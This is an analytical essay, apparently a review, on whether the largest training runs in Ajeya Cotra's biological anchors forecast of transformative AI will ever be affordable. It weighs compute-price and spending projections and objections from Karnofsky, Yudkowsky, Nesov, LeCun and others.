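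These are probabilities that a developer could afford the run, and Cotra uses them only as a rough guide to when transformative AI will arrive. She thinks they are too high for the near future, because regulation or another obstacle could delay an affordable run. She thinks they are too low for the distant future, because by then researchers will probably have found ways to build transformative AI other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

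In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra said she expected the error from leaving out such considerations to be smaller than the uncertainty already in the model. Her distribution for the compute requirement alone spans about 22 orders of magnitude. A range that wide is a reason not to read much into the difference between a median of 2050 and one of 2055, but the omitted considerations could still be large in absolute terms.

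In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. Her revisions included a lower price for compute. Her 2020 figure was based on a chip that was about to be replaced by one with two to three times the performance per dollar. It also used public rental prices, although large companies paid a half to a third as much, and assumed that developers used a third of a chip's theoretical speed when they were getting closer to half. Together, these three corrections raise compute per dollar by a factor of 6 to 14. Hadshar gives Cotra's revised 2025 figure as 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, nine or ten times the original.

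If nothing else in the model changed, a tenfold better starting price would make the long-horizon run affordable in about 2055 instead of the early 2060s. It would make no difference in 2100, because the price will have reached its limit by then. Cotra made one revision in the other direction after technology stocks fell, judging a billion-dollar run by 2025 somewhat less likely than before. But overall, effective compute has since grown faster per year than she forecast, according to an analysis by Crox that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* discusses.

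### What happens with slower curves

The result is sensitive to how long fast growth lasts, and a group of experienced forecasters expected much slower growth than Cotra did. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and the rest were experts on various catastrophic risks. Some questions corresponded to inputs in Cotra's model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of those.

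The superforecasters' median forecasts implied that the price of compute would halve every 4.1 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5. They expected the most expensive run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and their forecasts implied that this cost would double only every 8.4 years. Hadshar lists Cotra's doubling time for spending as 2.5 years, but Cotra's spreadsheet uses two. The longer doubling time delays the spending ceiling by about five years and has no effect by 2060. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra only about algorithms, with compute requirements halving every 1.6 years, but that question was about image recognition and went no further than 2030.

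Hadshar and the institute put these inputs into Cotra's model and kept her estimates of the compute requirement:

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters, fastest | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, slowest | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

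Most of the difference comes from the growth of spending, followed by the fall in compute prices. If the superforecasters' median rates continued until 2100, a developer would then spend about $19 billion on a run and get 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP per dollar, or about 5 × 10^33 FLOP in total. Cotra's model gives the same raw compute in 2060, forty years earlier. Even with a 10,000-fold algorithmic gain, the long-horizon run would cost about twice what the developer would spend in 2100.

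There are good reasons to discount the superforecasters' numbers. On the price question, five of the eight forecasters on one team used faulty data, according to the team's summary, and many participants relied on an outdated Wikipedia article. As a result, some predicted future prices higher than what buyers were already paying. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the largest run had passed the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024. The most expensive runs have since cost hundreds of millions of dollars, below Cotra's $1 billion but closer to it, in proportion, than to the superforecasters' $35 million. Both sides also underestimated how many FLOP a dollar would buy, the superforecasters by more.

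*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* concludes from these misses that the tournament's price forecasts deserve little weight, and adopts the superforecasters' fastest rate, which is close to Cotra's. That seems reasonable for the next decade or two. But a bad estimate of the price in 2024 is weak evidence about whether chips will keep improving until 2080, which Cotra had not researched much either.

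The superforecasters did not accept the rest of the model. When asked directly, they gave a median probability of 3.75% to transformative AI by 2070, whereas the model gives about 35% with their inputs. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, which is a stricter test than whether anyone can afford a training run. Still, the nearly tenfold gap suggests that they mostly doubted whether enough compute would produce such a change, rather than when anyone could afford it.

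### Why Karnofsky treats the method as a bound

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky addresses people with that kind of doubt, and he agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the method. He doesn't expect anybody to build transformative AI by training one enormous model through trial and error on year-long tasks. He thinks it more likely that narrow systems will prove useful, attract money and researchers, and generate data about how people work with them. Developers would then improve and combine these systems until, together, they could automate much of science, with no need for a single "master run."

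He also accepts that compute is probably not the only obstacle. Some tasks may lack good training data, or may be impossible to learn by trial and error however long the training lasts. A breakthrough in algorithms could also make the giant runs unnecessary. Cotra's model leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, so he does not see its median year as a best guess at what will happen. The central forecast of a climate model is such a guess, because climate modelers try to include every major influence on temperature.

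In 2020, nobody had enough compute to run a model the size of a human brain. He concludes from the model that, if Cotra's trends are roughly right, developers will within several decades have as much compute as even conservative estimates say they could need. Algorithms or training methods might then become the main obstacle, but companies would have a powerful incentive to overcome it and decades to do so. Someone who expects no transformative AI this century would have to think either that compute will fall far short of the forecast or that a very well-funded effort lasting decades will fail to overcome some other obstacle.

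To give a sense of how much compute this is, Karnofsky refers readers to Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude), which asks what AI researchers could build with a trillion times more compute. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so a run a trillion times larger would take 3 × 10^35. That is ten times the medium-horizon median but a three-hundredth of the long-horizon median. Karnofsky reads the essay as arguing that Cotra has a massive amount of computation in mind, and that "less could easily be enough".

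On Cotra's curves, effective compute reaches 3 × 10^35 FLOP in about 2050, given a 1,000-fold gain from algorithms. Kokotajlo thought she had set the requirement much too high. He has recalled that when he adjusted her inputs to match his own views, the median came out at around 2030. An intuition about what a trillion-fold increase would make possible isn't evidence of the usual kind, but it is fair to ask anyone who thinks the requirement is even higher which ability would remain out of reach, and why.

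Karnofsky turns the argument into probabilities by asking how surprised he would be if transformative AI had not arrived by a certain date. He then asks how far someone could disagree with him before he stopped understanding their reasons.

| By | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

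He would be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most subjects he would translate mild surprise into a probability of 60% to 65%, but here he lowers the figure to 50% because he thinks the burden of proof lies with those who predict something so dramatic. He would be significantly surprised if it had not arrived by 2100, and he puts the probability of arrival by then at two-thirds. This is lower than the 78% from Cotra's model, even though he thinks the model is more likely to predict transformative AI too late than too early.

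By 2060 he expects developers to be able to afford brain-sized models trained on very long tasks, which is roughly what the table above shows. By 2100 he expects them to be able to afford even the evolution run, which he regards as a very conservative requirement. The eighty years to 2100 are also longer than programmable computers had existed when he wrote, and he finds it hard to tell a reasonable story in which the remaining problems take longer than that.

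The weak point of this argument is that compute and algorithms are not fully separate problems. Karnofsky treats algorithms as something people could work on once compute was plentiful, but in Cotra's model, compute is plentiful enough for the largest runs only because she assumes that algorithms have already improved 10,000-fold or more. Without any improvement, a developer in 2060 could afford about 5 × 10^33 FLOP, less than even the medium-horizon median. If algorithmic progress stalled, training methods would remain inadequate and the largest runs would also remain too expensive. A sixfold improvement in algorithms would make the medium-horizon run affordable by 2060, so the argument holds up well if training on tasks lasting hours or days is enough, but it is much shakier if training needs year-long tasks.

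Task length also explains why he is more cautious about 2036. He thinks the boom in AI investment could reinforce itself, with profitable products funding better chips and algorithms, which would lead to more profitable products. But fifteen years might not be enough to assemble the right data and training environments, and if long tasks turn out to be important, he finds it hard to imagine that there will be enough compute. Cotra's original inputs support his doubt about compute, giving about 2 × 10^31 FLOP of effective compute in 2036 with the long-horizon rate of algorithmic progress, nearly six million times less than the long-horizon median.

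## The case that compute growth stops far short of them

Training compute grows fivefold a year mainly because developers keep spending more on it, and spending can't outgrow the economy for long. Skeptics therefore see the present growth as a one-time rise. Once a single project costs as much as investors are willing to fund, its compute can grow only as fast as chips improve and the economy expands. The two largest runs would then take most of a century to become affordable, if they ever did.

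### Growth at two speeds

The largest training run with a published estimate used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The long-horizon figure of 10^38 FLOP is 11.3 orders of magnitude larger, and the evolution figure of 10^41 FLOP is 14.3 orders of magnitude larger. How long it takes to close those gaps depends on which sources of compute growth continue.

| What grows after 2026 | Orders of magnitude a year | Time to 10^38 FLOP | Time to 10^41 FLOP |
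|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and chip performance per dollar, as now | 0.70 | 16 years | 20 years |
| Chip performance per dollar (49% a year), with budgets growing 3% a year | 0.19 | 61 years | 77 years |
| Chip performance per dollar alone | 0.17 | 65 years | 83 years |

On either of the slower paths, developers could afford the long-horizon run around 2090 and the evolution run only after 2100. These dates would come about seven years sooner if someone has already trained an unpublished model using 8 × 10^27 FLOP, the amount the fivefold trend would have reached by now.

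The table leaves out all improvements in algorithms since 2020. If those improvements have cut the requirement 140-fold, as five years of the trend in language models would imply, the gaps shrink by 2.1 orders of magnitude. With chip progress alone, the waits then fall to about 53 and 70 years, which puts both runs within the century. Further algorithmic gains would shorten the waits more.

In another respect, the table's assumption is optimistic: the FLOP a dollar buys keeps growing by 49% a year for the whole wait. Over 65 years, that would multiply it by about two hundred billion. Cotra's spreadsheet caps it at 10^24 FLOP per dollar. Starting from her revised 2025 price, growth of 49% a year would reach that cap in the mid-2050s, when most of the gap would remain.

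### When the money stops growing

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) gives dates for the slowdown in compute growth. Nesov tracks the cost of a training system, meaning an installation of chips that can train one model. He assumes that a training run lasts three and a half months and uses 40% of the chips' peak speed.

| Year | Training system | Peak FLOP/s | Cost | Run it allows (FLOP) |
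|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips (GPT-4) | 7 × 10^18 | not given | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 10^20 | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | Trend continued | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 |
| 2030 | Trend continued | not given | $770 billion | not given |

He has also used rounder figures of $150 billion for 2028 and $900 billion for 2030. His 2026 figures have held up, since Amazon's New Carlisle site cost an estimated $35 billion and Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s.

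Nesov thinks the 2028 system is "borderline plausible" and that the 2030 one probably can't happen unless AI has become far more capable by then. If budgets level off at $140 billion, compute grows only as fast as whole data centers get cheaper per unit of compute, which he puts at 1.4-fold a year. Compute now grows 3.55-fold a year, so each tenfold increase would take between three and four times as long as it does now. Training systems would have become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. Nesov does not project further, but at the same slower rate training runs would reach 10^38 raw FLOP in about 2092 and 10^41 in about 2112.

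He derived his ceiling on budgets from what customers might pay. A product that is mildly useful to everyone in the world earns today's technology giants something like $100 billion a year, and he thought the winning AI companies could earn about as much if their models don't get much better. That could pay for a $200 billion project every two years, with $140 billion of it going to computing hardware. If the models do get much better, the comparable market is the world's labor, worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, and there is no reason for budgets to stop at $200 billion. He thought nobody could confidently rule out the slow path, though he did not particularly expect it.

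That condition weakens the argument as a general forecast, but much less as an argument about the largest runs. A developer would need 10^38 FLOP only if far smaller runs had failed to produce transformative AI. By then, investors would have paid for runs of 10^28 and 10^30 FLOP without seeing the economy transformed. They might keep investing, since AI could still earn a great deal without being transformative, but those results would make larger budgets harder to justify.

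Readers of Nesov's post objected that Nvidia takes a large profit on its chips, which competition could remove. Nesov replied that this might save at most about 60% of a system's cost, which at 1.4-fold annual growth is worth less than three years out of 22. One commenter preferred to count physical output. If chip factories expanded production by 30% a year and chips of a given area became 20% faster each year, compute would grow about 1.56-fold a year.

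Nesov arrived at nearly the same rate by looking at past technology investment. The largest investment projects of the dot-com boom cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 money, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could invest about $80 billion a year. Similar growth from the 2028 level would allow an $840 billion training system in 2050 and bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. He expected a slump in the early 2030s, followed by a recovery. Budgets that grow 10% a year also grow faster than the economy, so this faster rate could not last until the end of the century.

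Benjamin Todd made the opposite objection, that the slow rate may be too high. Chipmakers pay for research out of sales, and he would have guessed that steady progress needs ever more research. If spending on chips levels off, so does the research budget, and hardware gains could drop to nearly zero. Nesov answered that advances in chipmaking take many years to arrive, so research from the boom could still improve hardware in the 2030s. But the largest runs need several decades of gains.

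Compute growth may also slow more gradually than Nesov projects. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning and use. That would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

### The dependence on Moore's law

Every path to the largest runs needs computing to keep getting cheaper for decades. People loosely call this trend Moore's law, after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's whole forecast amounts to little more than the assumption that the trend will continue. If computing gets cheaper indefinitely, developers can eventually afford any run, even a rerun of animal evolution, and the forecast's biological comparisons add little to that conclusion.

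Nostalgebraist pointed out that Cotra's model gives much lower odds when hardware improves less. Her own inputs give a 78% chance that a developer can afford a training run large enough for transformative AI by 2100. The chance falls to 52% if chips improve only about 860-fold, and to 34% if they never improve again. Nostalgebraist attributed the remaining 34% to her forecast for algorithms, and warned that she had researched algorithms least of all.

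A change of seven orders of magnitude in any input could reasonably be expected to change the answer. The fall from 78% to 34% is about six percentage points per order, which is what one would expect from a model that spreads its estimates of the requirement over some twenty orders. Moore's law is therefore only one influence on the overall forecast, but it comes close to deciding whether the two highest estimates become affordable. If a dollar still bought only the 4 × 10^17 FLOP that Cotra originally assumed for 2025, a developer who spent $2.4 trillion on a run in 2100 would get about 10^30 raw FLOP. Her largest algorithmic gains would raise that to 10^34 for the long-horizon anchor, which is too little by a factor of ten thousand, and to 10^35 for the evolution anchor, which is too little by a factor of a million.

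Her 78% also leaves out the chance that chips stop improving early. As Matthew Barnett points out in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, she gave the compute requirement a wide distribution but used a single forecast each for prices, spending and algorithms. Barnett also thought her hardware forecast was too optimistic. Chips have recently improved faster than she assumed, but a few years of fast progress are weak evidence about the 2070s.

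In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander replies to nostalgebraist that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that Cotra's model is useful for calculating a date given those assumptions. He adds that developers seem on track to build human-level AI before Moore's law breaks down, so the objection turned out not to matter much. But he credits nostalgebraist with seeing that a complicated model can depend on one or two poorly researched numbers. Cotra's dates were off because algorithmic progress was about 200% a year, not the 30% she assumed.

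The meteor comparison is unconvincing because a meteor strike this century is very unlikely, while an end to rapid chip progress is not. Alexander's other point is stronger, but it supports a different conclusion. If transformative AI arrives before chips stop improving, it will have needed far less than 10^38 FLOP. That would make the largest runs unnecessary, but it wouldn't show whether anyone could ever have paid for them.

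### Chips that cost more than people

A model also has to be cheap enough to run. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour. They list ten things that must all happen by 2043, from inventing the algorithms to avoiding a war over Taiwan, and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.4% chance of such AI by 2043.

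Two of the ten probabilities concern compute. One is a 16% chance that the cost of running the equivalent of one person falls below $25 an hour, and the other is a 46% chance that industry can then build enough chips and power plants. If both were certain and the other eight probabilities stayed the same, the estimated chance of transformative AGI by 2043 would rise from 0.4% to about 5%. So compute accounts for a good part of the pessimism, but even with unlimited compute the estimate would be low.

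They estimate that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, at least a hundred thousand times Cotra's figure. They are very unsure how much an AI would need, and give an 80% chance that it is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's figure. They say computer hardware is about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains. They expect it to improve by at most about two orders of magnitude in fifteen years, because the transistor has no real successor and its energy efficiency is already close to known physical limits. Sanders did his doctoral research on technologies that might outperform the silicon transistor, so their view of hardware is better informed than Cotra claimed hers was.

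Their brain estimate would also put the long-horizon run much further away. Cotra's training requirement rises about sixtyfold with each tenfold rise in the brain's computing rate, so a rate of 10^20 FLOP per second would raise the long-horizon figure from 10^38 to about 10^47. Of the growth paths above, only the present fivefold one would reach that. But few estimates of the brain's computing rate are that high, and their own wide range for what an AI would need includes values below Cotra's.

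Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also doubted that investors would pay for the factories. They argued that production would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, but that if it needed a billion, the "gargantuan investments" would be nearly impossible to make, especially with uncertain returns. Spending has continued to climb since they wrote. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on compute at about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion a year later, and Anthropic now spends nearly that much in a single quarter. Investors had not pulled back by 2026, but the argument was about investments far larger than any company has yet made, and investors could still refuse to fund runs of 10^38 FLOP.

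### Diminishing returns

Spending might also stop growing because each additional dollar achieves less. The philosopher Toby Ord told 80,000 Hours that every halving of a language model's remaining error has taken about a million times more compute. If that relation continued to hold, a 10^38 FLOP run would cut error less than fourfold compared with a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run, and a 10^41 FLOP run would cut it about fivefold. A small fall in error can accompany a large gain in ability, but investors might still hesitate to pay for another thousandfold increase in compute.

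In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord expected AI progress to show "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought developers could still increase the compute used for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched the compute used for the initial training on text, and then tenfold again. New data centers were also about to open. After that, developers can keep up the same pace only by increasing the whole budget. The forecast doesn't cover the size of training runs, but it bears on affordability because slower progress would give investors less reason to continue. It is too early to test the forecast, and Ord allowed that somebody might find a new way to use compute well, as has happened before.

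### Why slower growth need not prevent the largest runs

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* supposes that AI investment settles at a fixed share of GDP. Algorithms would still improve about threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, so effective compute would grow tenfold every 1.6 years. Counting the 140-fold algorithmic gain since 2020, that pace would reach 10^38 FLOP in about fifteen years and 10^41 in about twenty. This is about twice as long as it would take if spending kept rising, but still before 2050. However, another fifteen years of threefold algorithmic gains is doubtful with flat budgets, because researchers need compute for the experiments that improve algorithms. A commenter on Nesov's post guessed, with low confidence, that if AI companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve within two or three years.

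A more cautious answer doesn't depend on that pace. Cotra's model already includes the slowdown, with spending reaching its ceiling in the 2040s and chips improving about 32% a year, more slowly than Nesov's data centers. Whether the runs are affordable by 2100 depends on how far compute prices fall and algorithms improve. If a dollar buys 10^24 FLOP and algorithms have cut the long-horizon requirement 10,000-fold, that run costs $10 billion. At the same compute price, the evolution run costs $1 trillion after a 100,000-fold cut.

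At Nesov's plateau, budgets would nearly cover the cheaper of the two runs. Using a $140 billion system for three and a half months of its five-year life would account for about $8 billion of the system's cost. The evolution run would need more than a hundred times that amount, so the level at which budgets stop rising matters for that run.

Both prices assume that hardware reaches 10^24 FLOP per dollar. If hardware improved only another 100-fold from Cotra's revised 2025 price and then stopped for good, the long-horizon run would cost about $26 trillion even with the full algorithmic gain. However, an improvement of 18% a year from that 2025 price, well under half the recent rate, would reach 10^24 FLOP per dollar by 2100.

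## The case that something other than compute decides

The price of a 10^38 or 10^41 FLOP run matters only if someone needs the run and it would work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about human-level AI since the 1990s, expects researchers to find a much cheaper method first. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks today's methods lack something that more compute cannot supply. If either is right, cheaper chips and larger budgets will make little difference.

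### Why nobody might need the largest runs

Yudkowsky makes his case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue in which he also writes his opponents' lines, including those of a character called OpenPhil. He starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who forecast in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec had estimated from the workings of the retina that a brain performs about 10^13 operations a second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010. They reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argues that Moravec could graph only the available computing power, while the date also depends on how much people know about building minds and how much computing power the job takes at each level of knowledge.

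Yudkowsky thinks Cotra made the same mistake with a different biological quantity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argues that they will use computation just as differently. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain must spread its work across billions of neurons at once, whereas a chip can carry out a billion steps one after another. A skilled designer should therefore be able to get the same intelligence from fewer operations.

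He also expects the designers to look for ways to use less compute. Around 2006 he saw an estimate that evolution had used some 10^43 operations, a raw count like Cotra's 10^41. He dismissed it as far too high, because the main attraction of rerunning evolution was that it required no idea of how to design a mind. He estimates that gradient descent (the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters) has since cut the computation required by about ten orders of magnitude. Hardly anyone could have named gradient descent in advance, but he thinks anyone could have predicted that someone would find a method that needed less compute than evolution. He likewise expects someone to find a method that needs less compute than gradient descent on brain-sized networks.

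Cotra's forecast allows for better algorithms, by up to 10,000-fold for the long-horizon anchor and 100,000-fold for evolution. Yudkowsky objects to treating every new method as a faster version of an old one. He says that if new methods were only that, researchers could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with pre-2017 techniques and about twice the compute, and played professional-level Go with 2006 techniques and 8 to 16 times the compute of DeepMind's AlphaGo. He plainly thinks they could have done neither. The twofold figure comes from Cotra's assumed rate of progress. At the faster rate that researchers have since measured for language models, it would be about sevenfold, which makes the GPT-2 example less absurd but has little effect on the Go example.

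Mark Xu makes this objection more precise in a comment reprinted in Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022). He suggests that each method has a range of compute within which more compute helps, and that returns fall steeply above that range. In his view, old and new methods perform about equally well at small scales, and the new ones matter mostly because their range extends to larger amounts of compute.

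Paul Christiano, who helped Cotra with her report, gives an example from chess. A team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's compute budget with modern software, or less than a thousandth with modern hardware. Hardware therefore looks like the bigger contributor at the 1995 level of play, but Christiano adds that software does at the 2015 level, because nobody can realistically scale the 1995 program up that far.

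The long-horizon estimate depends on the harder kind of scaling, because it assumes that 2020 methods, given 10^38 FLOP, would reach a level of ability that no system had in 2020. The chess example is a reason to doubt this assumption, but it doesn't suggest that the method that eventually works will need little compute. A method that succeeds where an older one stalled could need any amount.

### Whether Karnofsky's reply answers the argument

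In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky points out that Cotra wrote that once the brute-force route is affordable, somebody may well have built transformative AI by it "or any cheaper route". She never assumed developers would use brute force. On this reading, her figure is a soft upper bound, and the forecast already allows for someone finding a cheaper method. Karnofsky also thinks the evolution figure has some relevance, even if it makes a poor median, because people can presumably use computation at least as intelligently as natural selection did. He would take the 20-watt comparison seriously too if AI had improved steadily with power use and begun to show insect-like abilities at insect-like power levels.

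This corrects Yudkowsky's account of what Cotra assumed, but Karnofsky concedes the point that matters for affordability. Neither expects a developer to pay for 10^38 FLOP of trial and error on year-long tasks. They disagree about when a cheaper approach will appear. Karnofsky sees little reason to be confident of a new paradigm by 2040, since neural networks have been a leading contender for most of the history of AI and had produced most of its breakthroughs for nearly a decade.

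Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagree about whether brute force would work at all. Yudkowsky denies that the estimate is a bound, because nobody knows that so much compute would produce the intended result. He suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky calls the opposite view "tentative and probably true", but the version he defends combines something fairly close to the GPT design with decades of new ideas and training environments. The bound then depends on that research succeeding as well as on compute, and a skeptic about compute doubts that the research will succeed.

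Yudkowsky's criticism gives him no grounds for saying that Cotra's dates are too late, because if brute force might fail, the true requirement could be higher than her estimate. His OpenPhil character raises this, and Yudkowsky admits there is "some justice" in it. He then argues that the biological estimate provides very little information about dates, and separately says he believes AI will arrive sooner. For the second claim, he relies on the fact that knowledge accumulates, so people find ways to do the same thing with fewer resources. That is a good argument about methods that already work, but it can't be used to predict when the first working method will appear. New approaches can also need more compute than the ones they replace, as he notes happened with the shift to training enormous networks.

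In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander found that no new paradigm had arrived by 2026 and that models had kept improving with scale much as expected. This counts against Yudkowsky's guess that the GPT design would soon stop improving, although nobody has trained the exact brain-sized network he described. Alexander still thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates, because Yudkowsky had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed quickly or somebody would replace it long before the 2050s.

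Yudkowsky also said that an improvement within deep learning would be enough to upset Cotra's calculation if it reduced the compute needed for training much faster than by half every two years. The measured pace for language models has been nearly three times that rate. So far, events fit his belief that the largest runs are unnecessary better than his expectation of a new paradigm.

Alexander gives another reason to doubt that anyone needs to train on year-long tasks. Most human projects take less than a year or can be divided into parts that do, and a company can finish a long project even if few of its employees stay from start to finish. This makes the medium-horizon anchor more plausible than the long one. But somebody has to divide the project sensibly, and that judgment may take years to learn.

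### Why enough compute might still fail

Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist trying to predict when people will build spaceships. Because the Moon travels through space, the scientist measures it and extends the trend in the length of ocean liners to find when they will be as long as the Moon, which gives 2052. The trend may be accurate, but making a ship longer doesn't bring it any closer to spaceflight.

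Alexander answers that compute, unlike length, can substitute for knowledge. Someone who didn't know how to play Go well could search every possible game, and someone who didn't know how to design a mind could rerun evolution. But this shows only that some amount of compute would be enough. Searching every game of Go would take far more compute than exists in the world, and transformative AI might need more than 10^41 FLOP.

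Besides paying for the compute, a developer has to set up the training so that the model gets a huge number of tries at the key task, and Karnofsky allows that this may be prohibitively difficult. On Cotra's central numbers, the long-horizon run needs about 650 trillion years of experience, which the world's eight billion people would take about 80,000 years to live through.

Nearly all the tries would therefore have to be simulated. This is easy for chess, where a program only has to apply the rules, and fairly easy for mathematics, where a program can check a formal proof. It is much harder for drug development. A simulator can show whether a drug works only if it correctly models what the drug does in the human body, which is what the researchers are trying to find out. A developer could in principle calculate the drug's effects from the laws of physics, but simulating bodies in that much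 detail could cost far more than the training.

People learn to develop drugs, so the task can be learned. It is less clear whether a network that starts out knowing nothing could learn it by repeated trial and error.

LeCun argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. He left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems that predict what will happen in the physical world and choose actions accordingly. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (Yang, 2026) relays his reasoning from an interview. A large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, and the 20 to 30 trillion tokens of public text come to roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in some 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerves, which also comes to about 100 terabytes.

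In Seoul in October 2026, he gave the more practical example of driving. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) that he granted language models are very good at programming and mathematics, where the sequences are predictable. But he said nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could, though any teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice.

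The terabyte comparison is weak evidence. Most visual input repeats what the eye received a moment earlier, and children born blind learn to talk and reason without it. The driving example leaves out the sixteen years of experience a teenager brings to the first lesson. It is still the better argument, because companies have for years had strong commercial reasons to build such a car.

LeCun is also criticizing a narrower kind of training than Cotra had in mind. Her long-horizon run would not train on text alone, since no collection of text contains hundreds of trillions of examples that each cover a year of experience. If he is right, scaling up language models won't lead to human-level AI, but training world models with 10^38 FLOP might.

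LeCun's statements about language models also vary in strength. The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* repeats his remark to Wired that they would not lead to human-level intelligence "at all". Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that at a conference in June he allowed that improving them could be one path, but "kind of a slow way". The difference matters because if the path is only slow, enough compute would eventually get there and Karnofsky's bound would still hold. LeCun also has a stake in the answer, since AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion to pursue the alternative, though the companies that build language models have an even larger stake on the other side.

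*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) argues that a deployed model, unlike a child, who learns from birth onwards, learns essentially nothing. When its surroundings change, human experts have to collect new data and rebuild it. Cotra would agree that models need to be able to keep learning. Her long-horizon run is a search for a model that learns new skills as efficiently as a person does, so the dispute is over whether a large enough search would find one.

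*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) concludes that robust long-horizon reasoning, among other abilities, will require "advances beyond scaling alone". That judgment concerns the shortcomings of today's systems and can't show what would happen at 10^38 FLOP, because the largest training run with a published estimate is eleven orders of magnitude smaller.

### Whether incentives will remove the obstacle

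Karnofsky answers all such worries by saying that if algorithms or training methods became the bottleneck, there would be "powerful incentives (and multiple decades)" to deal with it. This assumes, among other things, that money can buy progress on the problem. In the comments under his reply to Yudkowsky, one reader calculates that a company spending $10 billion on a run could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years, building training environments and collecting data. Another reader answers that this seems promising only because the familiar cases are the easy ones. A company can pay translators for matching texts in two languages, but it wouldn't know what examples to order for a task whose structure nobody understands.

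The incentives also have to last, and after enough disappointing runs investors might leave before researchers solved the problem.

Computing offers some good precedents. In a passage Alexander quotes, Cotra cites commercial software whose time to solve a standard set of optimization problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. Chipmakers kept supercomputers on Moravec's schedule for twenty years. In both industries, though, engineers could measure exactly what they were trying to improve and sell each small improvement.

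Neural networks did not advance as steadily. Yudkowsky recalls that in 2006 researchers could hardly train a network more than a few layers deep. That year the Netflix Prize offered a million dollars for better film recommendations, and the winning entry of 2007 averaged the output of 107 models because nobody knew how to put the same effort into one better model. Deep learning removed that obstacle within several years. But Yudkowsky traces its start to a 2006 result by Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov on training deeper networks, while the prize money rewarded other techniques.

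In a comment that Alexander discusses, Carl Shulman argues that more compute helps researchers improve algorithms as well as run them, partly because they can do more experiments. If so, incentives help mainly by funding compute, and researchers should find missing methods faster when compute is plentiful. That would support Karnofsky's position.

The computing speed Moravec said was needed arrived in 2008, but eighteen years later nobody has built transformative AI, despite heavy spending in the later years. One can reply that Moravec left out the compute needed for training, in which case compute was the obstacle all along. Karnofsky, whose own median is around 2060, even considers the forecast impressive for its time. But another eighteen-year delay would matter, because on Cotra's curves, which already include her algorithmic gains, the evolution run becomes affordable only in the late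 2070s. The wait would then last almost until 2100.

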